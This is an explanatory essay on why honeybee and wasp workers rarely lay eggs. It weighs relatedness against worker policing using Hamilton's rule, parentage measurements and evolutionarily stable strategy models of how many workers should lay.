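# Enforced altruism versus relatedness as explanations of cooperation in insect societies

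## Why is it surprising that most worker insects do not lay eggs?

A honeybee (*Apis mellifera*) colony has one queen and tens of thousands of workers, who are her daughters. The workers build the comb, feed the larvae and collect food, and they also have ovaries. The biologists Ratnieks and Helanterä note in *The evolution of extreme altruism and inequality in insect societies* that a colony may hold 50,000 females able to lay eggs, yet the queen is the mother of all the colony's females and 99.9 per cent of its males. While she is alive, fewer than one worker in 1,000 tries to lay.

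Biologists call this altruism, meaning an action that lowers the actor's own lifetime reproduction and benefits someone else. The usual explanation is that a gene that makes workers help can spread if the relatives they help carry copies of it. If so, workers should give up the most reproduction in the most closely related colonies, yet honeybee workers show extreme restraint and their colonies are not among the most closely related. Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population, so random pairs score 0 and clones score 1. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters, and their average relatedness is only about 0.3. Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that such low relatedness could not produce this restraint alone, and that honeybee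 workers hold back largely because their nestmates eat the eggs of any worker that lays.

### Queens, workers and unfertilised eggs

Ants, bees and wasps have a sex-determination system called haplodiploidy. Fertilised eggs become females, with one set of chromosomes from each parent, and unfertilised eggs become males, with a single set from their mother. A male therefore has no father and can have daughters but no sons.

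A queen mates and stores the sperm, using it to fertilize eggs that will become daughters and leaving eggs that will become sons unfertilized. In honeybees, stingless bees, hornets and their relatives, and most ants, workers have lost the ability to mate but still have ovaries. With rare exceptions, these workers cannot produce daughters, but they can produce sons without mating.

When a honeybee worker lays an egg, she is therefore competing only over who will be the mother of the colony's males, and the egg she displaces would most likely have become one of her brothers. Her sons do not take her sisters' places, so her close relatedness to her sisters does not explain her restraint.

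### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the conditions under which a gene for helping spreads. Selection favours helping when

rB > C

where r is the relatedness of the helper to the recipient, B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper, with benefit and cost both counted in reproduction. The quantity that selection tends to increase is then inclusive fitness: an individual's own reproduction plus its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. None of this requires an insect to recognise its kin or to calculate anything. The rule describes which genes become more common.

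Suppose a worker can either rear one son or put the same effort into feeding the queen's brood. She is related to a son by 0.5 and to a brother by 0.25, so giving up the son loses her 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If her feeding lets the colony raise two extra brothers, she gains 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and breaks even. Selection favours helping if she adds more than two brothers and laying if she adds fewer. Because the son she gives up is also a relative, both sides of Hamilton's rule must be weighted by relatedness, and most calculations about egg-laying workers use the rule in this form.

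### How closely a worker is related to the brood

In *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, Olejarz, Allen and colleagues derive the standard relatedness values by tracing a single gene chosen at random from a worker. The gene is equally likely to have come from her mother or her father.

Half of a worker's genes go into each egg she lays, so her relatedness to a son is 0.5. A brother carries a given gene of hers only if she inherited it from their mother (probability 1/2) and their mother also passed that copy to him (probability 1/2), so her relatedness to a brother is 0.25. The number of males the queen mated with doesn't affect this figure, because none of them contributed genes to the brother.

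A worker's relatedness to her sisters depends on how many males fathered them. The maternal half of the genome again contributes 0.25. A male has only one set of chromosomes, so all his daughters inherit the same genes from him. If k males fathered equal shares of the workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/k. A worker's average relatedness to her sisters is therefore 0.25 + 0.5/k. Each sister passes half her genes to a son, so a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is half of that, or 0.125 + 0.25/k.

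| Fathers (k) | Example | Own son | Brother | Sister, on average | Sister's son, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stingless bees, most bumblebees | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | common wasp, roughly | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | honeybee | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The last column averages a worker's relatedness to two kinds of nephew. Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster (2001), in *Inclusive fitness theory*, give 0.375 for a full sister's son and 0.125 for a half-sister's. In a honeybee colony nine out of ten sisters are half-sisters, so the mean is 0.15. Fathers rarely have equal numbers of offspring, so k is the number of equally successful fathers that would produce the observed relatedness, and it can be a fraction.

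In every row, a worker is more closely related to her own son than to any other male the colony might rear. If laying did not harm the colony, she would always gain by replacing a brother with a son, however many times her mother had mated. The lost work can hold her back, because laying workers generally do less in the nest. If all of them laid and none worked, the colony would die and no one would leave any descendants.

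How much that lost work matters to a worker depends on k, the number of males that fathered the colony's workers. Suppose the extra siblings the colony could raise are sisters and brothers in equal numbers. With one father, her average relatedness to them is (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5, the same as to a son, so a worker who gives up one son breaks even if the colony gains one sibling. With ten fathers, the average falls to 0.275, and she needs about 1.8 siblings for each son she gives up. Honeybee workers, whose colonies have many fathers, should therefore be much harder to keep from laying than bumblebee workers, whose colonies usually have one, yet honeybee workers almost never lay when their colony has a queen.

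*When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) calculates relatedness by multiplying the genes shared with a relative by how much that relative's sex contributes to future generations. The values in the table apply where queens produce practically all males. Males then count half as much as females, because a male passes genes only to daughters. If workers lay eggs, those daughters also give him grandsons in the same colony, so males become more valuable. If workers produce every male, a worker's relatedness to her son on this scale rises from 0.5 to 1. Sons still rank above brothers, but calculations for a population with little policing have to use the higher values.

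Hamilton noticed that haplodiploidy makes a female more closely related to her full sisters (0.75) than to her own daughters, and he suggested that this was why ants, bees and wasps had evolved worker castes so often. Ratnieks and colleagues recount that the first two referees of his paper could not understand it. The third, John Maynard Smith, also found the mathematics hard, but the point about haplodiploidy caught his attention. The argument has since lost most of its support. A colony rears brothers as well as sisters, and a female's relatedness to her brothers is only 0.25, so the average is 0.5, the same as for full siblings in species where both sexes have two parents. Workers also evolved in termites, which are not haplodiploid because their males have fathers.

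Comparative evidence now weakly supports the same conclusion. In 2026 Bonifacii, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, in *No Evidence That Haplodiploidy Favours the Evolution of Eusociality*, analysed 5,678 insect species. (Eusocial societies are those in which some members specialise in helping others reproduce.) Earlier studies had counted each origin of eusociality among ants, bees and wasps as separate evidence for haplodiploidy, but the whole group inherited haplodiploidy from one ancestor, so those origins count as a single test. This left ten independent comparisons between a haplodiploid lineage and a related one without it. Six showed no difference in how common eusociality was, three favoured the haplodiploid side and one favoured the other. Bonifacii and colleagues estimate that even if the three-to-one ratio were real, a good chance of detecting it would require about 30 comparisons that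 showed a difference. Haplodiploidy may therefore have had a small effect, but it cannot be relied on as the explanation of why workers help. It matters here because it lets unmated workers have sons and because it determines the values in the table.

### Voluntary and enforced altruism

Ratnieks and Wenseleers define voluntary altruism as the level of altruism that selection favours without coercion, and enforced altruism as the level it favours when group members block or punish selfish acts. Neither term refers to what an insect wants. A worker that never develops her ovaries looks the same in both cases, but selection produced her for different reasons.

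Workers and queens enforce cooperation through policing, which means eating eggs laid by workers or attacking the workers that lay them. This is called worker policing when other workers do it and queen policing when the queen does. In some ants, direct attacks cause the victim's ovaries to shrink. Egg-eating works more slowly, through natural selection. A worker whose eggs are eaten can lay again the next day, and she need not learn anything from the loss. But to lay, she has to develop her ovaries and cut back on other work, whether or not her eggs survive. If nestmates eat nearly all of them, she gets almost nothing in return, so over many generations selection reduces the tendency to lay. Wenseleers and colleagues call this evolved self-restraint acquiescence.

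The two explanations predict different patterns across species. If restraint is mostly voluntary, fewer workers should lay where they are more closely related to each other. If it is mostly enforced, fewer should lay where policing is more effective, meaning that worker-laid eggs survive less well relative to the queen's. Species vary enough to test these predictions. Among hornets and their relatives alone, Ratnieks and colleagues report between one and seven effective fathers per colony, in species that otherwise live in much the same way.

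Both predictions can be true together. If two species police equally well, relatedness should still affect how much their workers restrain themselves. But policing varies between species, and there are reasons to expect more of it where workers are less closely related. The table suggests why, since a honeybee worker is less related to her nephews than to her brothers. A strong effect of policing could therefore hide the effect of relatedness in a simple comparison, or even reverse it, so that the least related colonies have the most restrained workers. The honeybee seems to be an example. Workers in colonies that have lost their queen stop policing and rear a last batch of males before the colony dies out, so their behaviour gives some idea of how much restraint relatedness produces by itself.

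The dispute is also about how much enforcement explains. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think that without coercion most workers would still work, because family levels of relatedness are enough for that, but a substantial minority would lay eggs, and in the honeybee about half would. In their view, enforcement explains why almost no workers lay eggs instead of many.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

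Worker altruism began millions of years ago in small families, before there were specialised workers. Explaining its origin depends on relatedness in those families, and the honeybee's 0.3 is a poor guide to that. Boomsma (2013), in *Beyond promiscuity*, argues that societies with permanently distinct castes evolved only from strictly monogamous ancestors. Ratnieks and Helanterä, who stress enforcement in modern colonies, also think high relatedness was almost certainly necessary at the start. Olejarz and colleagues, however, built a genetic model in which non-reproductive workers evolve readily even when queens mate several times, provided the colony's output rises in the right way as more workers give up laying. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, reworked that analysis to include genes that make workers partly sterile as well as genes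 with all-or-nothing effects, and defended the link between single mating and worker sterility.

What maintains altruism today is a separate question from how it evolved, because it concerns workers that already belong to a caste and cannot mate but still have working ovaries. Single mating might have been essential for workers to evolve, and policing might still be the reason so few of them lay eggs now. Honeybees could therefore have had monogamous ancestors even though a queen may now mate with ten males, but that ancestry does not explain why her daughters rarely lay eggs.

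Workers that eat other workers' eggs also need an evolutionary explanation, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers offer two possible benefits of this policing. It may raise the colony's total output, for instance by pushing would-be layers back to work, or it may raise the policing workers' relatedness to the males the colony rears. In a honeybee colony, a worker that eats a nestmate's egg and so makes room for a son of the queen replaces a male related to her by 0.15, on average, with one related by 0.25. If workers police for this reason, then kinship explains the policing, even where policing, rather than kinship, explains why their nestmates do not lay.

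## How is worker egg-laying measured, and how often does it succeed?

A colony can lack workers' sons because few workers lay eggs, or because nestmates destroy the eggs that workers lay. To tell these apart, biologists measure attempts by examining workers' ovaries or watching who lays, and measure successes by identifying the mother of each male that the colony rears to the pupal or adult stage.

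### Counting the workers that try

Researchers dissect workers from a nest under a microscope and examine the egg cells in their ovaries. A common rule counts a worker as reproductive when her largest egg cell is at least half the size of a mature egg. Ovaries develop by degrees, so the count depends on the cut-off. For *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) dissected 3,176 workers from three colonies. He found some ovary development in 3.5 per cent and distinguishable egg cells in 1 per cent, but no full-sized eggs. An earlier sample of 10,634 workers contained about seven that met the half-size rule and, as Visscher notes, two with well-developed eggs.

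Dissection shows how many workers seem ready to lay, but not whether they actually lay or how many eggs each produces. A few busy layers can greatly affect the total number of eggs. Visscher estimates that a honeybee worker could lay at most five to ten eggs a day, and that fewer than 0.01 per cent of a colony's workers could account for all the worker-laid eggs he found.

The alternative is to watch the comb and record each egg as a female lays it. Most of a queen's eggs will become daughters and do not compete with workers' eggs, so the observer also has to know what share of the queen's eggs are male. In nests of the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, observers saw workers lay 361 eggs and queens lay 520. About 38 per cent of the queens' eggs, or roughly 195, were male, so workers laid about 65 per cent of the male eggs (361 of about 556). Watching the comb is impractical in a honeybee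 hive because so few workers lay.

### Assigning males to their mothers

Because males have no father, their parentage is fairly easy to trace. Geneticists usually use microsatellites, stretches of DNA that often differ in length between individuals because a short sequence repeats a variable number of times. Suppose a queen's two versions of one microsatellite have lengths 100 and 104, and her only mate had length 110. Each of her workers carries 110 and either 100 or 104. The queen's sons can only have 100 or 104, so a male with 110 must be a worker's son. But half of the workers' sons inherit the version their mother got from the queen, and this microsatellite cannot distinguish them from the queen's sons.

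Testing more markers reveals more of the workers' sons. If each marker is as informative as this one and they are inherited independently, two would reveal 75 per cent of the sons and four about 94 per cent. They reveal fewer when the queen and her mate share a version of a marker. So researchers calculate the chance that their markers would reveal a worker's son, and multiply it by the number of males tested to get the number of "assignable" males. If they test 100 males with markers that would reveal 80 per cent of workers' sons, and find eight such sons, they divide eight by 80 and estimate that 10 per cent of the males are workers' sons.

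Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, gathered genetic estimates of this kind for 50 species and added the correction where the original study had left it out. The number of assignable males ranged from 10 to 677, and small samples can easily miss rare events. If none of ten assignable males is a worker's son, the true share of workers' sons could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. If one male in 1,000 is a worker's son, even a sample of 677 has about an even chance of containing none.

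Measuring this in honeybees therefore required a marker that could be checked in thousands of males. *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides by Ratnieks, describes how Visscher used cordovan, a recessive gene that gives bees a pale body. In his colonies, the queen had two copies of the pale version and her mates had the normal one. All the workers then looked normal and all the queen's sons were pale, while half of the workers' sons were pale and half normal. Any normal-coloured male had to be a worker's son, and for each of these there should have been another worker's son that was pale and looked like the queen's. Visscher found 37 normal-coloured males in 11 colonies. After correction for the pale workers' sons, workers' sons made up 0.13 per cent of adult males, which is the source of the usual figure of about one in 1,000.

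### The 1989 egg-transfer experiment

Ratnieks and Visscher, in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), tested directly whether workers treat queen-laid and worker-laid eggs differently. They chose the honeybee because its queens mate with many males, which made policing likely.

In the procedure Ratnieks describes, researchers took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They used forceps to move the eggs into neighbouring drone cells, the larger cells in which honeybees rear males. They then put the comb into a third hive, which had a queen, between two frames of brood and above a queen excluder, a grid that lets workers through but not the queen. Workers were therefore responsible for any eggs that disappeared. The researchers checked the comb at intervals, and within an hour many of the worker-laid eggs had gone while queen-laid eggs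 remained.

After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained (0.67 per cent), compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45 per cent). These totals come from 24 trials in 20 colonies. In the slides, Ratnieks mentions only 15 colonies, all of which discriminated against worker-laid eggs.

More than half of the queen's eggs also disappeared, so the loss of worker-laid eggs cannot all be attributed to policing. Transfer by forceps may damage eggs, and workers may remove some queen-laid eggs by mistake. The evidence for policing is the difference between the two survival rates.

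### Calculating policing effectiveness

Policing effectiveness, P, compares the two rates. If w is the proportion of worker-laid eggs that survive and q the proportion of queen-laid eggs that survive, then

P = 1 − w/q

P is 0 when queen-laid and worker-laid eggs survive equally well and 1 when no worker-laid egg survives. For the 1989 experiment it is 1 − 0.0067/0.452, or 98.5 per cent. Honeybee eggs take about three days to hatch, but most policing happens in the first day, and a comparison over three days gives a similar 97.7 per cent. Ratnieks and Visscher also found that workers do not discriminate between larvae from the two kinds of egg, so egg survival should be enough to measure policing.

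A second method needs no egg transfers. Let e be the share of male eggs that workers lay and a the share of adult males that are workers' sons. Of every 100 male eggs, 100e come from workers and 100(1 − e) from the queen. If the first group survives at rate w and the second at rate q, then the ratio of workers' sons to queen's sons among adults is

a/(1 − a) = (e × w)/((1 − e) × q)

Solving this for w/q and subtracting the result from 1 gives

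P = 1 − (a/e) × (1 − e)/(1 − a)

In the tree wasp, workers lay 65 per cent of the male eggs but mother only 9.8 per cent of the adult males, which puts the effectiveness of policing (P) at 94 per cent. Egg-survival trials in the same species give an estimate of 90 per cent.

For the honeybee, the colour marker gives the value of a. The share of eggs, e, is harder to measure because nestmates eat most worker-laid eggs before anyone can inspect the comb. Visscher chose four colonies whose queens had an uncommon form of an enzyme, malate dehydrogenase, and whose workers had mostly also inherited a different form from their fathers. For its first day an egg contains only its mother's forms of the enzyme, so an egg with a form that the queen lacked must have been laid by a worker. He put empty drone comb among the brood and collected the eggs that appeared, either after two hours by day or after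 16 hours overnight.

Workers had certainly laid 8 of the 413 eggs in the two-hour collections and 4 of the 1,549 in the overnight ones. Some workers had the same enzyme type as the queen, and allowing for their eggs raised workers' estimated shares to 2.75 per cent and 0.29 per cent. The overnight share was much lower because nestmates had more time to remove the eggs.

Visscher then estimated what share of the male eggs workers had laid, before any were removed. He placed worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies and counted them every 15 minutes. Workers removed them at a rate of about 2.6 per cent a minute, halving their number in 27 minutes. At that rate, the two-hour collections implied that workers had laid 9 per cent of the male eggs, and the overnight collections implied 7 per cent. The best estimate from both sets together was 7.4 per cent, though they were consistent with anything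 from about 4 to 14 per cent.

With e = 0.07 and a = 0.001,

P = 1 − (0.001/0.07) × (0.93/0.999) = 0.987

or about 99 per cent. Wenseleers and colleagues reach the same figure from the same two shares, and it agrees well with the transfer experiment.

The agreement between the two estimates of P is slightly less impressive than it looks. The figure of 7 per cent rests on 12 eggs, and seven of the eight in the two-hour collections came from one colony, though Visscher's test found no significant difference between colonies. It also depends on a measured rate of egg removal, so the second estimate of P includes some policing data. But P changes only slightly with e, from 97.6 to 99.4 per cent across Visscher's range of 4 to 14 per cent. Even using the unextrapolated 2.75 per cent from the two-hour collections, P is 96.5 per cent. We can therefore be much more certain that few worker-laid eggs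 survive than we can be about how many eggs workers lay.

### What can distort the figures

In some ants and stingless bees, workers lay trophic eggs, which nestmates eat and which would never have become males. Hammond and Keller give this as a reason for relying on genetic data instead of behaviour. Counting trophic eggs as reproductive could greatly overstate how effective policing is. In a hypothetical colony without policing, workers lay 50 eggs, 40 of them trophic, and the queen lays 50 male eggs. An observer who took all the workers' eggs for reproductive ones would put e at 50 per cent. Workers laid only 10 of the 60 real male eggs, so a is 17 per cent, and the second formula gives a policing effectiveness of 80 per cent when the true value is zero.

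Deaths from other causes don't bias the estimate of policing if they affect worker-laid and queen-laid eggs equally, since they reduce w and q in the same proportion. But if worker-laid eggs are more likely to die on their own, both formulas include the extra deaths in policing. Some biologists have argued that worker-laid honeybee eggs are less viable. P also rises whether workers or the queen eat the workers' eggs, so it can't be used to tell which of them is responsible.

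Another drawback of transferred eggs is that they come from a different colony. The thesis *Reproductive conflicts in honeybee colonies* presents evidence that workers recognise where an egg comes from and concludes that standard policing experiments overestimate egg removal. This effect would cancel out of P if it were equally strong for queen-laid and worker-laid eggs, but it might not be. However, Visscher's collections came from workers laying in their own hives, and they also suggest rapid removal.

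The rate of removal also varies over time and between colonies. Workers cannot keep removing eggs at Visscher's rate of 2.6 per cent a minute for the three days before hatching, because then practically no worker-laid egg would hatch, and a few do. Workers may be less selective about older eggs, or some eggs may be more acceptable from the start. Châline (2004), in *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*, found large differences in policing between normal colonies with queens, so results from two or three hives may not be typical.

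Season can affect every measure. Visscher collected his eggs from June to August, when all four colonies were rearing males, but he missed the swarming season, when colonies divide and new queens mate. He saw no sign of a seasonal pattern in the available evidence on honeybees. In other studies, dissections early in the year could miss workers that lay later, and males sampled at one time may not represent all those produced that year.

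### Why one measure is not enough

A geneticist could find that 0.1 per cent of adult males are workers' sons in colonies that are otherwise very different. The middle row below uses the honeybee estimates, and the other two use invented figures.

| Share of male eggs laid by workers | Policing effectiveness | Share of adult males that are workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 7% | 98.7% | 0.1% |
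| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the first colony, workers hold back from laying eggs and nobody polices. In the last, workers lay half of the male eggs, but nestmates destroy nearly all of the workers' eggs. Workers' sons are rare among the adults in both, so adult parentage alone can't distinguish self-restraint from policing. Hammond and Keller found that queens produced most males in most species, and they credited self-restraint and policing together.

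Counting adult males can miss worker egg-laying entirely, as it would have in a honeybee colony that Châline studied. The colony had lost its queen and could not replace her, but its workers kept policing, which is unusual. Many workers activated their ovaries and laid eggs, but the colony reared no males.

Ovary dissection can show that very few honeybee workers are ready to lay, but not whether their restraint is voluntary or enforced. Also measuring P, the effectiveness of policing, shows that it is high enough to make enforcement plausible. Visscher (1998), in *Colony integration and reproductive conflict in honey bees*, suggests that policing of both developing ovaries and eggs may be why most workers are completely sterile. But a single species with very little laying and very effective policing cannot show that the policing caused the low rate of laying. Testing this requires a prediction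 of how many workers should lay at a given level of policing, and data from species in which that level differs.

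## How many workers should lay eggs, with and without policing?

Before 2004, biologists had only verbal arguments about how many workers should lay, and these contradicted each other. Andrew Bourke suggested in 1988 that low relatedness should make workers more selfish, so more of them should lay. In the same year, Ratnieks showed that low relatedness caused by a queen mating with several males should favour policing, so fewer should lay. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) put both effects into one model. *When Resistance Is Useless* applied a simpler version to particular species.

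Both papers look for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a behaviour that no rare alternative can beat once most of the population follows it. Here, the behaviour is a worker's probability of laying eggs, z. If all workers have the same probability, z is also the share of workers that lay. At the ESS, a gene that made workers slightly more or less likely to lay would not spread.

### The balance without policing

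Both models assume that a worker that lays eggs stops working. In the simplest version, the colony's output falls in proportion to the share of workers that lay, so if 10 per cent lay, the colony rears 10 per cent fewer young queens and males. Eggs are never in short supply. Wenseleers and colleagues point out that a honeybee worker can lay about ten eggs a day, so five workers could supply a colony that rears 50 males a day. Extra laying workers therefore add no males and only compete over whose sons the colony rears.

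Suppose that in a large colony of n workers, one more worker switches from working to laying. She joins about nz other layers and becomes the mother of a fraction 1/(nz) of the males. Each of her sons takes the place of a sister's son. If a son is worth 1 to her and a sister's son is worth r, her relatedness to her sisters, then she gains

(1 − r)/(nz)

Only n(1 − z) workers are still working, so the loss of one lowers the colony's output by a fraction 1/(n(1 − z)). The colony rears fewer males, worth r each to her, and fewer young queens, who are her sisters and are also worth r. She loses

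2r/(n(1 − z))

When few workers lay, each layer has a large share of the males, and the gain exceeds the loss. As more workers lay, the gain shrinks and the loss grows, until they are equal at

z = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

The queen's sons do not appear in this formula because, without policing, thousands of laying workers would swamp her eggs.

A colony that has lost its queen rears only males, so a worker who stops working does not reduce the number of young queens it produces. The loss is then r/(n(1 − z)), which equals the gain from laying when z = 1 − r. Egg-eating would not change this result, because the males would be workers' sons whichever eggs survived.

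| Fathers | Relatedness between workers (r) | Predicted layers, colony with a queen | Predicted layers, colony without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 54% | 70% |

Higher relatedness reduces laying in colonies with and without policing, as expected from Hamilton's rule. But even full sisters should not stop laying completely, because if almost no workers laid, the first few to do so would mother most of the males.

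The model predicts that 70 per cent of workers in a queenless honeybee colony should lay eggs, but only about 36 per cent have active ovaries a month after the queen is removed. Ratnieks and Wenseleers round this to 40 per cent and call it close to the predicted 54 per cent, but that prediction is for a colony with a queen. The model does better on a less precise prediction, that queenless colonies should have more layers than they can use. In queenless honeybee and wasp colonies, workers lay several eggs in a cell that has room for only one male.

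Wenseleers and colleagues also derived the balance in several other ways. In one, they calculated whether a rare gene that slightly raises the probability of laying would become more common. In a queenless colony, this gave a stable share of (n − 1)/4n with one father and (n − 1)/2n with two. In large colonies these shares approach 25 and 50 per cent, the same values as in the table.

### Why a son can be worth 1

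The values of 1 and r are double the usual ones for a son and a sister's son, because males have higher reproductive value when workers are their mothers.

To see why, trace a gene backwards through the generations. A gene in a queen came from her father half the time. If queens are the mothers of all males, a gene in a male never came from a father. Over many generations, a third of the ancestry then runs through males and two-thirds through females, so with equal numbers of each sex a male is worth half as much as a female. If workers are the mothers of all males, a gene in a male came from a worker, and she had it from her own father half the time. Males and females then contribute equally. In general, if workers' sons make up a share m of all males, a male's value relative to a female's is

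1/(2 − m)

This is 0.5 when m is 0 and 1 when m is 1. With the usual, lower values for sons and sisters' sons, the predicted shares of workers that lay eggs in colonies with a queen would be 10, 25 and 44 per cent. The correction raises these shares noticeably, but it does not change the predictions for queenless colonies, where both the gain and the loss are in males.

### Could a higher cost of laying replace policing?

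A colony's output might fall faster or slower than in proportion to the number of layers. Wenseleers and colleagues allow for this by making output equal to (1 − z) raised to a power, here called c. When c is 1 the cost is proportional. When c is 5, each of the first few layers costs the colony as much as losing five workers, perhaps because layers harass others as well as doing no work themselves. Without policing, the stable share in a large colony with a queen becomes

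z = (1 − r)/(1 + (2c − 1)r)

When c is 5, this proportion is 19 per cent for the honeybee and 3 per cent for a species whose workers are full sisters. High cost and high relatedness together could therefore produce considerable restraint without policing.

Without policing, relatedness and the cost of worker laying could not plausibly produce as much restraint as honeybees show. To bring the predicted share of laying workers down to the observed 0.07 per cent, c, which sets how sharply laying reduces the colony's output, would have to be about 1,700. About 25 layers in a colony of 35,000 would then cut output by more than two-thirds, and no known cost of worker laying is nearly that large.

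### How much policing makes laying unprofitable

Policing reduces what a worker gains by laying eggs without reducing what the colony loses when she stops working. If policing is effective enough, even the first worker to lay would do better to keep working.

Let S be the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs, so that S = 1 − P, where P is policing effectiveness. Let q now stand for the number of male eggs that the queen lays for every one laid by a single laying worker. (In the formula for P, q stood for the survival of queen-laid eggs.) In a colony where no other worker lays, a worker who starts to do so replaces a fraction S/q of the queen's sons with her own. The queen is the mother of practically all males, so the ordinary relatedness values apply: 0.5 to a son and 0.25 to a brother. The worker gains

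(S/q) × (0.5 − 0.25)

The colony loses 1/n of its output, which consists of brothers, related to her by 0.25, and sisters, related by r. She loses

(1/n) × (0.25 + r)

Laying does not pay if the gain is smaller than the loss. Rearranging gives the critical level of policing, above which no worker should lay:

P > 1 − (1 + 4r)/(n/q)

In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers and colleagues use r = 0.3, n = 35,000 and q = 25 for the honeybee. The critical level, 1 − (1 + 4r)/(n/q), is then 1 − 2.2/1,400, or 99.8 per cent. For the European hornet (*Vespa crabro*), they use r = 0.67, n = 400 and q = 2.5, which gives 1 − 3.68/160, or 97.7 per cent.

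The honeybee needs stricter policing partly because its workers are less closely related, but mainly because its colonies are so large. In a colony of 35,000, one worker contributes so little that she loses little by giving up work, and even a very small chance of rearing a son makes up for that loss.

A more fertile queen lowers the critical level, because each worker-laid egg then faces more competition. The formulas in both papers give fewer laying workers at higher q, although each paper also contains a sentence that implies the opposite.

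### Acquiescence

Above the critical level, acquiescence (the self-restraint that selection favours under policing) should be complete, so no workers should lay eggs. The same reasoning applies to larvae that could try to become queens.

Acquiescence explains how a colony can have effective policing but few worker-laid eggs to remove. If workers kept laying and nestmates ate 99.9 per cent of their eggs, the queen would still produce nearly all the males, but the colony would lose a great deal of work, which it keeps when workers acquiesce.

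### Does honeybee policing reach the critical level?

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compiled measurements for ten species and put policing effectiveness in the honeybee at 98.4 per cent, short of the required 99.8 per cent. The gap matters to a laying worker because it greatly changes how many of her eggs survive. At 98.4 per cent, a worker's egg is 1.6 per cent as likely to survive as a queen's, ten times the figure of about 0.16 per cent at the critical level.

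Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In the 1989 transfer experiment, 9 of the 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained after 24 hours. If policing had been at the critical level, the expected number would have been about one.

Below the critical level, some workers should lay, and the model predicts how many. For a large colony with a proportional cost, the published equation simplifies to

2u²(1 + r)z² + 2u[(1 + 4r) − u(1 − r)]z + (1 + 4r) − u = 0

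where u is nS/q. This is the number of surviving worker-laid eggs there would be, for each surviving male egg of the queen's, if every worker laid. For the honeybee at 98.4 per cent policing, u is 1,400 × 0.016, or 22.4, and solving for z gives 49 per cent.

| Policing effectiveness | Predicted share of workers laying | Predicted share of males that are workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | over 99% |
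| 90% | 53% | 99% |
| 98.4% | 49% | 92% |
| 99% | 47% | 87% |
| 99.5% | 39% | 73% |
| 99.8% | 14% | 28% |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0% |

With these parameters, the model fails badly for the honeybee. It predicts that destroying 98.4 per cent of worker-laid eggs should reduce the share of workers that lay only from 54 to 49 per cent, but the observed share is 0.07 per cent. There are so many workers that, if half of them laid, the few eggs that escaped destruction would still outnumber the queen's sons by about 11 to 1. In fact, only 0.13 per cent of males are workers' sons.

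*When Resistance Is Useless* puts the effectiveness of honeybee policing at about 99 per cent and gives 99.8 per cent as the level above which no worker should lay. Wenseleers and colleagues conclude that so few workers lay in the honeybee and three wasps because of policing, and not because of kinship alone. They are right that kinship alone is not enough, since the model predicts that about half of honeybee workers should lay without policing. But it still predicts 47 per cent when policing is 99 per cent effective, which the paper's discussion does not mention. In the paper's graph of the equation, the honeybee curve reaches zero only at the extreme right-hand edge. In this model, policing could produce the observed restraint only if it were stricter than the measurements indicate or if some other quantity in the model were wrong.

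### What could close the gap

At 98.4 per cent policing, the first worker to lay would gain about ten times what she loses. Any explanation has to account for this tenfold difference, and three of the model's assumptions might do so.

One is the value of q. If q is about 255 instead of 25, the critical level falls to 98.4 per cent, and there is some evidence that q is high. Workers lay an estimated 7.3 per cent of male eggs, so the queen lays 12.7 times as many as all the workers combined. If 0.07 per cent of 35,000 workers lay eggs, there are about 25 laying workers, and the queen lays 310 times as many male eggs as the average laying worker. With q at 310, the critical level is 98.0 per cent, which is below the measured level of policing.

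This would rescue the model, but the figure of 310 depends on which workers count as layers. The 0.07 per cent includes every worker with an egg cell at least half the size of a mature egg. Bee Culture's *A Closer Look*, summarising a 1993 study by Ratnieks, reports that only about one worker in 10,000 had a fully developed egg. If only those workers lay, q is about 44, the critical level is 99.7 per cent, and most of the gap remains.

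A q of 310 also implies that laying workers lay very few eggs. If each laid ten eggs a day, the queen would have to lay 3,100 male eggs a day, in a colony that might rear 50 males. If the queen laid 100 male eggs a day, a typical laying worker would lay one about every three days. That is possible, but the model does not explain why a worker who has given up her other work would lay so few eggs. If she has not given it up, the model overstates how much her laying harms the colony.

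The harm that a laying worker does to the colony, c, is also uncertain. With q at 25, the critical level falls to 98.4 per cent if c is about 10, meaning that each rare layer harms the colony as much as the loss of ten workers would. A layer that simply stopped working would do less harm than this. Fights, wasted eggs and the time other workers spend policing would add to the harm, but a factor of ten seems high.

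The third possibility is that workers attack layers. Honeybee workers attack nestmates with developed ovaries, but Wenseleers and colleagues say that nobody knows how much this reduces laying, and they leave it out. They think the omission is probably not serious, because egg-eating is the more common form of policing. But it could matter a great deal in the honeybee, where attacks that prevented nine-tenths of a worker's laying would account for the whole difference without any change to q or c.

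These corrections multiply, so none has to be tenfold. If q were a little over twice the assumed value, each layer reduced the colony's work by a little over twice her own share, and attacks more than halved her laying, the three together would be enough. I find such a combination more plausible than any single correction, though no one has measured all three in the same colonies.

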